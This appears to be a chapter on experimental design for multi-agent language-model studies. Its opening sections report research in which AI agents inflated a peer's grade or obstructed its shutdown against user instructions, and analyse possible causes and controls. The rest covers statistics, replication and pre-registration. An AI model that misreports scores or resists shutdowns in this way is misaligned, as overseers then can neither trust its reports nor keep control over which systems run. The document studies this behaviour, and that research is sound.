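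Research on "peer preservation" shows why these controls are needed. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six companies. All eight sometimes acted to prevent another AI model from being shut down, even though this went against the user's instructions and nobody had told them to protect it.

### Grading a colleague

In one scenario, an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain scores 20 answers by another AI agent, its peer, to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. According to a policy document, the company will shut down any agent that averages below 80%. The researchers prepared the answers so that an accurate score falls below this threshold, but the agent can save its peer by inflating the score. Other scenarios gave agents more direct ways to obstruct a shutdown.

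An inflated score isn't necessarily an attempt at protection, since a model may mark generously or overlook mistakes. The researchers therefore also ran a baseline that never mentions a shutdown policy, and calculated

protection = share of inflated scores with the shutdown rule − share without it

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent raises its peer's score above the threshold in 30 of 50 runs with the shutdown rule and in 10 of 50 without it. Protection is then 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of marking errors and general generosity, which should be the same in both versions. But it can't show whether the agent is responding to the threat to this particular peer or to the seriousness of a shutdown, whoever faces it.

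To test whether the relationship matters, the researchers varied the agent's record of past dealings with the peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, gives the full wording. Each record summarises 47 rounds of economic games, including 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent and a "good" peer both cooperated in 14 of those 15 rounds, compared with 7 for a "neutral" peer and 2 for a "bad" one. The overall trust scores are 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10, respectively. The researchers chose games because games are unrelated to grading, so the agent has less reason to see the peer as useful for its work.

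The history reached the agent in one of three ways: in a company file it came across during the task, in both such a file and its standing instructions, or in a memory summary it retrieved before starting. The more prominent the history, the greater the risk that it steers the agent.

The peer in the grading is only a name, a record and a set of prepared answers. No second agent takes part, and the 47 rounds never took place. The experiment therefore tests how an agent responds to a relationship it reads about, and the agent may respond differently to one that develops over many rounds. The record also includes judgements of the peers' conduct. It describes the good peer as one that "values fairness and long-term relationship over short-term exploitation", and the bad peer as one that does the opposite. The two peers therefore differ in the praise they receive as well as in their behaviour.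 Listing only their moves would avoid this.

The highest published rates come from the scenarios with more direct methods. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash obstructed the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials in one scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in up to 97% in another. These rates are extremes and are weak evidence of how often a typical model inflates a grade. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly instead, arguing for instance that its peer deserved an appeal. Such refusals can lower the rate of inflated scores even though the agent is still resisting the shutdown, so the researchers counted them separately.

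The models protected good peers more strongly than bad ones, but they protected both. The difference is evidence that the described history influences the agent. The protection of bad peers is harder to explain as loyalty, because their described history gives the agent no reason to be loyal to them.

### The same test with a human employee

An independent team repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

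When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged, they also got values different from those they had published. The developer may have changed the model in the meantime, which outsiders can't check. The replication also found that more reasoning before the answer increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The direction of the history effect is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

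The original study had no human peer. Dawn Song, who led it, told Kahn in April 2026 that her team had not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a person's job. The replication team tested this on four models, keeping the relationship history but replacing the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. The models' protection of the human did not differ significantly from their protection of the AI peer.

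A swap like this works only if the agent registers who the peer is. To check this, the team had a separate model judge, from the agent's final report alone, whether the subject was a person or an AI. It classified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the reports on employees and as an AI in at least 95.7% of those on AI peers. The agents had therefore read the description, so missing it can't explain the lack of a clear difference. The check is needed because agents don't always read what they are given. In another part of the replication, a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B, opened its memory in only about 46% of runs until the team added a reminder.

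If the agents were protecting their peers out of loyalty to other AIs, they should have protected the AI more than the employee. The lack of a significant difference weakens that explanation, although a real difference may still exist. Several other explanations remain open, and the table shows what each would predict, including for a test in which the only consequence of a low score is that a simple sorting script is retired.

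| Explanation | AI peer | Human employee | Sorting script | Good history compared with bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty among AIs | Protected | Protected less or not at all | Not protected | More protection |
| Dislike of causing harm | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Little difference |
| Leniency when a score has serious consequences | Protected | Protected | Protected | Little difference |
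| Acting out a story about loyal colleagues | Protected | Protected | Not protected | More protection |

No single row of the table explains all the results. A dislike of causing harm, or leniency, would explain why bad peers also receive protection, but not why good peers receive more. The story about colleagues explains only the extra protection for good peers, so both may contribute. A real attachment to anyone who has cooperated, human or AI, would also explain the extra protection.

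Swapping the AI partner for a human also changes the penalty, since a person is fired and a model is shut down. The model being tested may treat one penalty as much worse than the other. It could then protect both partners about equally and still favour one of them, if that preference happened to offset the difference in harm. A better-matched version would give both partners the same penalty, such as removal from a project.

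Other evidence counts against a general preference for AIs over people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent distribute points between two recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but this preference disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. If the agents generally preferred AIs to people, they should have favoured their own group more strongly in that case.

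Agents had almost nothing but the group label on which to base their choices, so the experiment may exaggerate how much groups matter elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also report that the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human. Researchers who tell an agent that its partner is a person therefore need to check whether the agent treats that as true.

### What the critics said, and what the follow-up adds

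Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports that some critics argued the models might have recognised the scenarios as simulations. A model that recognises a test may write what a loyal robot would do in a story. Replacing the AI partner with a human employee can't show whether this happened, because a model could act out a loyal colleague in that version too. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai offered a related explanation, that we should expect models trained on human data to be protective because people are.

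Potter replied on X, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," and says the name describes the outcome. This agrees with the original study's list of possible causes, which Kahn reports as role-play, patterns from the training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and perhaps a real motive. The experiments support the claim that the described peer and the threat of shutdown change what these models do, but they don't identify which cause is responsible.

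The follow-up contains a control for several of the objections, each of which changes one part of the original design.

| Objection | What the follow-up changes | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and peer have the same model name | The peer is called Claude, Gemini, Llama or the invented "Alpha" | If protection persists, a shared name isn't necessary |
| The trust games suggest loyalty | The memory describes chats about weather, travel, languages and astronomy | If protection persists, a record of cooperation isn't necessary |
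| The company is obviously fictional | The company has the name of the model's real developer | If protection persists, the invented name isn't its cause |
| The agent misunderstood the task | The policy or the user explicitly asks for objective grades | If protection persists, a misunderstanding is unlikely |
| The prompt encourages agents to act independently | The researchers delete that passage | If protection persists, the passage isn't necessary |
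| Agents preserve anything valuable | A customer database takes the peer's place | If agents save the database as often, the behaviour isn't about peers |

A sensible control is to delete the passage about acting independently from the prompts Song's team used. It instructed agents to develop a plan, to keep working until nothing was left to do, and not to ask for permission. Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language of that kind. The passage about independence is milder, but it could still make an agent more willing to depart from its task.

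The follow-up also moved two of the scenarios into software that companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often protected its peer there too, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the researchers' own software. In 16 runs, however, agents discovered that an important file was a dummy. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, which is some evidence against the idea that models protect peers only while a test looks real to them. But 16 runs are few, and the agents that noticed the dummy were the ones that had inspected it most thoroughly.

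Another addition makes the agent choose between an AI peer and a human partner. Both have a trust score of 9.5 after 47 rounds, and the agent can save either the peer or a file that matters to the person. This measures which one the agent prioritises, whereas the replication measured how much it protects each when there is no conflict. The results can differ without contradiction, since an agent may protect both when it can and still put people first. The stakes are also unequal, because the peer would lose its existence and the person would lose research data or personal documents. An agent that saved the peer might therefore be responding to the greater loss rather than favouring AIs.

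### Telling an agent that it faces its own copy

The original peer shared the agent's model name, which raises the question of whether agents treat copies of themselves differently from other AIs. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the player's own model name.

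In the first two studies the own-name label was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 always played Qwen3. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning before each move, and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. The table gives the average change in contributions when the prompt gave the player's own name as the opponent's. "Collective" means that both players were prompted to put the common good first, and "selfish" that both were prompted to maximise their own points.

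| Player | Collective, first study | Collective, second study | Selfish, first study | Selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Long and Teplica conclude that the label matters and that the changes carried over to the second study in a weaker form. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second overstates the consistency between the studies. Across nine combinations of instructions and four models, the effect changed sign in 14 of 36 cases, though some of these differences were not significant. An agent with a stable attachment to its copies should not become less generous towards them because the researchers reworded the rules.

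The repeated reminders may have caused part of the first result. Sonnet 4's responses in 41 rounds included comments about being reminded of the rules or of its opponent, including one complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder". All came from games with the own-name label. That label is also more specific than "another AI agent". To separate the effect of naming a specific model from the effect of using the model's own name, researchers would need a third version that names a different model, for example by telling GPT-4o that it is playing Claude.

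In the third study, four real copies of one model played together, and only the label varied. Seven of twelve comparisons were significant. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when the label gave its own name, whereas in the first study it had contributed less. Since the players were copies under both labels, this study isolates the effect of the description. It can't show whether playing a real copy itself makes a difference, for instance because copies tend to make the same moves.

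A label can also change what an agent expects its partner to do. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models a game in which players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone reasons perfectly, the best guess is 0. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and "AI models like you".

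Kim interprets this as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the label as information about their opponents' skill. The average gap between other AIs and similar AIs was only 1.15 points, compared with 15.64 between humans and other AIs, although twelve of the 21 models were typically already at 0 against other AIs and couldn't go lower. Likewise, in a game like Long and Teplica's, an agent that doesn't favour copies may still contribute more to one because it expects the copy to contribute.

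The best evidence that agents favour their own model family comes from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which compared five models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for other models. The paper calls this "apparent" regard because it is hard to establish that concern for the recipient caused the behaviour. The finding is compatible with the result on human employees, since an agent could favour its own family over other AIs and still protect people just as much.

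### The identity swaps for the token study

The token study's final choice already rules out one of these problems. Neither recipient can act again, so the player's expectations about their behaviour shouldn't affect how it divides its tokens. The recipients' identities may still matter. F compares gifts to the partner with gifts to the newcomer. If the prompt described only the partner as human, F would combine the effect of the shared past with any preference for humans, so most of the swaps must apply to both recipients.

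| Version | What the prompt states before the final choice | What an F of about 1.8 (invented) would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | The partner and the newcomer are both people | The preference isn't specific to AI partners |
| Same model | Both run on the player's own model | The preference extends to copies |
| Different model | Both run on another model, which the prompt names | A shared model isn't necessary |
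| Simple programs | Both follow fixed rules | A partner with no choice in its gifts is enough |
| New names | Both have new names, and the records stay the same | The preference follows the record, not the name |
| Replaced partner | A new agent without the old one's memory has taken over the partner's name | The name and record are enough, whoever receives the tokens |

Replacing the partner is the most direct test of friendship, defined earlier as a bond between two particular individuals. If the player gives as many tokens to the replacement as to the agent that shared the 30 rounds, it is giving to a name with a history rather than to a particular agent. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter should also tell the player in the prompt that a new agent has taken over the newcomer's name.

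Researchers should introduce these descriptions only after round 30. A player told at the start that its partners were people might give differently throughout the run, and the histories would no longer match. To keep the histories identical, the software can save the state of the run before the final choice and repeat that choice once with each description. Researchers should check the saved messages, because a partner that wrote "as an AI" in round 9 can't convincingly be described as a person in round 31. The prompt should also state that a token is worth the same to every recipient, since a model may otherwise act as if only people can use tokens.

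Asking the player separately, after the choice, who the two recipients were would show whether it had registered the description. For the comparison of models, researchers should vary the real partner as well as the label. They can separate the effect of the description from any effect of the partner's actual behaviour by using both copies and non-copies as partners and describing each truthfully in some runs and falsely in others. This requires new runs, because a different model would have played the 30 rounds differently.

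New runs are also needed to test whether bonds depend on meeting the same agent repeatedly. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 50% with changing ones. But with changing partners, Phi also received no history of its opponent, and the opponent had no memory, so any of these changes could explain the increase. In the token study, the software could reassign partners every round while keeping each player's record the same length.

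Suppose F is 1.8 with AI recipients, 1.7 with human recipients and 1.6 with a replaced partner (all invented figures). The researchers could report that agents favour a recipient whose name is attached to a shared past. They could not call this loyalty among AIs, because the preference was about as strong for people. Nor could they call it friendship, because most of the preference remained when the partner was replaced by an agent that had never met the player.

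## Deciding how many runs are needed

Suppose F, the preference for an old partner in the token study, is 1.8 in one version and 1.6 in another (both values are invented). The difference may be real, or it may be no larger than the difference between two batches of runs of the same version. Researchers can tell which only if they have enough runs and count their evidence correctly. Miscounting is easy because a single run produces so much data. Fourteen runs of the token study contain 112 agents and 3,360 decisions about tokens, but only 14 independent observations.

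### Why agents that have interacted don't count separately

Standard statistical tests assume that observations are independent. But if one agent gives generously in round 2 of a run, others may give more, and all eight agents then make their final choice with a history of generosity in their prompts. In another run, no agent may make that early gift. Because the eight final choices in a run partly reflect the same chance event, the eighth adds much less information than a choice from a new run would.

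Ecologists have argued about this problem for decades. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates at depths of 1 and 10 metres in a lake. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags would suggest that the spots differ, but it wouldn't show that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of testing a treatment's effect with observations that are not independent repetitions of the treatment. It occurred in 27% of the 176 experimental studies Hurlbert checked, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

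Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of randomisation, independence and hypothesis testing. Whether or not this holds for field ecology, one agent's behaviour can clearly depend on another's in the same run, because the software copies one agent's output into another's prompt.

A simple remedy, given in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), is to summarise each run by one number and do all the statistics on those numbers. The token study already does this by averaging the eight players' differences into one F per run. Averaging needn't waste information. Lin (2025) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that when all the groups are the same size, it is mathematically equivalent to more elaborate models that keep every response.

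### What 112 agents are worth

The error from treating agents in the same run as independent depends on the number of agents per run, *k*, and the correlation between them, ρ (the intraclass correlation).

Let σ² be the variance of a single agent's result. The variance of the sum of *k* results is the sum of their *k* variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the run's average:

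[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = (σ² / *k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

If the agents were independent, the variance would be σ²/*k*. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is therefore the ratio of the true variance to the variance researchers would calculate if they assumed independence. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative.

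In the token study, *k* is 8. With an invented ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8, so the 112 agents give as much information as 112 / 3.8, or about 29, independent ones. Adding agents to each run would barely help, because a run of eight already counts as 2.1 independent agents and a run of any size counts as at most 1/ρ = 2.5.

Counting agents instead of runs can change the conclusion. Suppose that F averages 1.5 over the 14 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs (invented figures). At a ρ of 0.4, the standard deviation between individual agents is about 1.74. A researcher who counts 112 agents gets a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.8 and concludes that the data support the claim that F is at least 1. The correct interval, based on 14 runs, is 0.8 to 2.2, which leaves the claim undecided. Real data show the same tendency. In Zheng and colleagues' Riverton scenario,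 one difference had a P of 0.002 when tested by agent and 0.055 when tested by run, although the two tests also used different methods.

The correlation can also be negative, for instance if agents compete for a fixed pot and one agent's gain is another's loss. Treating each agent as an independent observation would then understate the evidence. Analysis by run is correct either way and doesn't require researchers to guess ρ.

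### Calculating the number of runs

To plan the number of runs, researchers need the smallest effect of interest, the standard deviation between runs, and the power they want. Power is the probability that the experiment will detect the effect if it exists, and 80% is a common choice. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / smallest effect]²

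The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and they add up to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 1.2 tokens and a smallest effect of 1 token, the formula gives (2.8 × 1.2)² = 11.3, which rounds up to 12 runs. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this adds about 1.96²/2, or 1.9 runs, to the 11.3. The total is 13.2, which rounds up to 14 runs.

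These 14 runs give an 80% chance of distinguishing an F of 1 from an F of 0. They give about the same chance of refuting the claim if F is 0, because the interval will then usually lie entirely below 1 (the reasoning behind an equivalence test). Supporting the claim is harder, since the interval must lie entirely above 1. The table shows how many runs each question needs. All the inputs are invented.

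| Question | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Is F different from 0, if it is really 1? | 14 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of 1.5 | 20 |
| The same, if F is really 0.5 | 48 |
| Is F above 1, if it is really 1.8? | 20 |
| Does F differ between the main version and a control, if the gap is really 1? | 24 of each |

Comparing two versions takes more runs because both averages are uncertain. Detecting the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 would take more than 560 runs of each version, which is a good reason not to interpret it. Researchers can sometimes avoid many of these extra runs by pairing, as in the identity swaps, where both versions of the final choice come from the same saved run. When the paired values have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has the same standard deviation as F itself, so 14 saved runs are enough to detect a gap of 1.

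The standard deviation is usually the least reliable input. If a pilot of five runs gives 1.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.4. Data on people can't replace a pilot, because language models often vary much less than people do, and Lin advises using pilot data from the model itself. Lin also says that researchers can decide beforehand how narrow the interval should be, instead of fixing the number of runs, and continue until they reach that width. For an interval of F ± 0.5, this would take about 25 runs.

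When results vary little between runs, an effect too small to matter can still be statistically significant. For example, if F averaged 0.1 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs (both figures are invented), 14 runs would make that average highly statistically significant, though it is far below the smallest effect of interest.

### Permutation tests, and why three against three is too few

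With few runs, researchers may not want to assume that their results follow a bell curve. An exact permutation test avoids this assumption. If the version made no difference, the labels "main" and "control" would be interchangeable, so the researchers list every way of assigning the labels to the runs and calculate the difference between the averages for each. The P value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

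In an invented example, three runs of the main version give F values of 2.1, 1.7 and 1.6, and three runs of a control give 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs to label "main". The actual labelling gives the largest possible difference, and swapping the two labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction. A two-sided permutation test counts both, so P is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the smallest P possible with three runs of each version, so a wider gap between them would not lower it.

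| Runs per version | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Four runs per version is the minimum that can reach significance, and only if every run of one version exceeds every run of the other. The calculation above still determines how many runs are needed for adequate power. A paired design needs at least six pairs. Each pair can point in either direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 (0.063) with five pairs and 2/64 (0.031) with six.

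Researchers must shuffle condition labels among whole runs rather than among individual agents. The six runs above contain 48 agents, which can be divided into two halves in about 32 trillion ways. Shuffling agents could therefore produce a very small P value, but nearly all of those divisions would put agents that played together into different conditions, which could never have happened in the experiment.

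The order of the runs also matters. Hurlbert recommends interspersing treatments so that a chance event doesn't affect only one of them. If researchers finish all the main runs one week and start the controls the next, an unannounced model update between the two can look like an effect of the control. Alternating main and control runs, or running them in random order, spreads the update's effects across both.

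### A hundred runs of one prompt

Repeating a run reduces only the uncertainty that comes from differences between runs. If all 14 runs of the token study use the same wording, scenario and model, they support a conclusion about that combination only. Similarly, Hurlbert's researcher could use several bags of leaves at a single spot to describe that spot, but would need bags at several points to describe a depth, and in several lakes to describe lakes of that kind.

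Wording affects behaviour enough to be a practical problem. Ye and colleagues described the payoffs of the same prisoner's dilemma in neutral, moral and risk-related terms, and the moral description generally led to more cooperation. A hundred runs with the moral wording would give a very precise estimate of cooperation, but only for that wording.

The arithmetic resembles that of the design effect. Suppose that F varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.6, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of 1.2 (both invented). With *V* wordings and *R* runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

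0.6²/*V* + 1.2²/(*V* × *R*)

Adding runs per wording shrinks only the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all such wordings.

| Design | Standard error of F |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 14 runs | 0.68 |
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.61 |
| 7 wordings, 2 runs each | 0.39 |
| 14 wordings, 1 run each | 0.36 |

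Fourteen runs spread over 14 wordings are far more informative about wordings in general than 100 runs of a single wording. Seven wordings with two runs each are almost as good, and they also let researchers separate the variation between wordings from the variation between runs of the same wording. The wordings must all describe the same game, so a version that adds a line about loyalty belongs in a different experiment.

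Studies in which language models rate texts have the same problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that accounted for choices such as the prompt and the judge. In the paper's simulations, confidence intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value less often as more items were rated, because they narrowed around an estimate that was still off.

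The largest source of variance depends on the task. In a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, while in a multiple-choice test of knowledge most of the variance came from the questions. Messing recommends finding the largest source with a small pilot that varies everything at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings to illustrate the trade-off between repeating runs and varying the prompt and model. Five repetitions with one prompt and one model raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, but four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

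Models are harder to sample than wordings because there are few of them. They may also share training data, so even three models from different companies aren't fully independent. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as describing only those models. Kishore allows researchers to treat a chosen set of models as fixed, which gives better precision, as long as they claim nothing about other models. They could then conclude that the three models they tested favoured old partners, but not that AI agents in general do.

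*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in groups of agents, is unusually careful about what its runs can show. Its 468 runs cover only three models, four topics and three seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices), and runs with the same seed share their starting opinions and networks. The paper therefore says that its tests show consistency across these models, topics and seeds but do not establish that the results generalise.

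### When the group grows

Researchers also often choose the number of agents per run once and never vary it. The clearest example of why this number matters is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the naming game with the same payoffs and five-round memory as the original experiment, but with only two words to choose from. The researchers tested four models with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

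The researchers measured probabilities once in each model and had simulated agents draw on them, as the original study did for its large populations. This was feasible because an agent in this game can be in only 1,365 memory states. In checks, the simulated agents closely matched agents that queried the model directly. For groups of 24, the researchers ran every combination of model and word pair 1,000 times and compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group settled on.

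Some groups amplified the preferences of single agents, some developed a preference where single agents had none, and some settled on the word that single agents had disfavoured. The direction also depended on the model. Single agents had nearly the same tendency between "her" and "his" in all four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

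Group size changed these results considerably. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups were more likely to settle on "African".

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Testing only groups of three would have shown a mild preference, while testing only groups of 1,000 would have shown a near certainty. Each result would have been correct for its group size, but adding runs at one size would not have revealed the result at the other. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so an experiment with four agents would have missed the reversal.

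Flint and colleagues explain the pattern by the smaller role of chance in larger groups. A few lucky matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group such accidents average out, and a slight but consistent tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups never agreed on two of the word pairs.

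These thresholds won't carry over to a team that writes software, because the game is very simple, all agents in a group share a model, and any agent can meet any other. Preferences still grew stronger with group size when agents could add short justifications to their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version. There is strong evidence that group size can change a result, but only weak evidence of how much it does so in other settings.

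Group size also has large effects in other games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for social dilemmas. They then simulated users who copied the model and attitude (selfish or collective) of peers who earned more. They scored each group's total earnings from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best), averaged over 100 runs. In the public goods game, the score was 65% with groups of four and 4% with groups of 64. In a game about sharing a natural resource, it fell from 91% to 15%.

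In the public goods game, however, adding players also reduced each player's return from contributing. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplication factor at 2, so a player got back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Players in larger groups therefore had a stronger incentive to contribute nothing. Keeping the individual return constant would have required a larger factor in larger groups, which would have raised the total gain from cooperating.

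Larger groups of agents may also fail to coordinate because no agent keeps its choice fixed. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a game in which players adjusted their guesses after feedback on the group as a whole. People and models both did worse in larger groups, and the drop was often greater for models. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same guess for a whole game. This left fewer players to coordinate, and more people did it in larger groups.

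In the token study, each pair of agents would have less contact in a larger group. If each agent gave one token at random per round, the average pair in a group of 32 would exchange only 1.9 tokens over 30 rounds, compared with 8.6 in a group of eight. A lower F in the larger group might then mean only that the partners had interacted less. Extending the game to about 133 rounds would restore the contact but also give each agent a much longer history to read. Researchers making claims about groups of more than eight agents could run the larger group for 30 rounds and for 133, and check whether F changes in the same direction in both.

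## Registering the plan before the runs

The token study now involves dozens of choices, from the wording of the prompt to the number of agents. Researchers who make these choices after seeing results can easily pick the ones that favour their claim, often without noticing. Pre-registration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis that researchers make before collecting data.

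Suppose, for illustration, that F comes out at 0.4, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers could drop two runs in which the agents seemed confused, or try other statistical tests until one is significant. They could notice that agents with even numbers favoured their partners and write the paper as if they had predicted this. Methodologists call this HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). If the researchers had tested four models, they could publish only the one that showed a preference. Readers couldn't detect any of this from the paper alone, but with a dated plan they can compare what the researchers planned with what they did.

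If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent analyses have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the actual chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

An analysis that follows the registered plan is confirmatory, and any other analysis is exploratory. Exploratory results can be true and important, but their P values mean less because nobody knows how many other patterns the researchers would also have been willing to report.

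### The lesson from research on people

Psychologists took up pre-registration after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat a set of psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

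Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives these figures and argues that experiments on AI now need the same remedy. Vaccaro also cites evidence that pre-registered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration prevents selective reporting. However, researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

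### Why agent experiments are more exposed

Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much another attempt costs and how many choices the researcher has. Experiments on people give the researcher many choices, but recruiting participants is expensive. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are also cheap to rerun, and they leave almost every choice to the researcher.

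In the token study, searching for a prompt that produces a significant result would cost little. Each run needs 248 replies from the model, 240 during the rounds and eight for the final choices. At an illustrative price of one cent per reply, testing one version of the prompt in 14 runs would cost about $35, and testing 20 versions would cost about $700. If agents had no preference at all, the chance that at least one version showed a significant preference for the partner would be about 40%. The same search with people would take 2,240 participants. The paper would not show that the researcher had tried and discarded 19 other versions.

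Vaccaro's catalogue lists 31 such choices in seven groups. The examples in the last column apply them to the token study.

| Stage | Choices in the catalogue | How a researcher could tilt the token study |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Model family, version, sampling settings, computing budget, fine-tuned or base model | Report only the model that favours old partners |
| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests | Lengthen the memory until gifts to the partner rise |
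| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, amount of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Reword the final question until F passes 1 |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of answers per condition | Add runs only to a version that is nearly significant |
| Processing replies | Reading and coding replies, refusals, validity rules, retries | Exclude refusals after seeing that this raises F |
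| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, test, adjustments, number of measures, exclusions | Count only players who gave something away |
| Reporting | Omitted results, hypotheses written afterwards, hidden pilots | Present the ninth prompt as the first |

Most of these choices are legitimate and necessary, but they become a problem when researchers let the results guide them. One entry in the catalogue is too coarse for research on groups. It combines the number of agents, their roles and who can talk to whom, although group size alone can reverse a result, as it did in the naming game.

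### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro measured how much such choices can matter by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The simulation combined nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications, each a full set of choices of model, prompt, settings, scoring rule and statistical test.

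Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each model. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick three models from different companies and report a consistent, human-like bias. This would look like a robustness check, but other choices of models would have supported the opposite conclusion.

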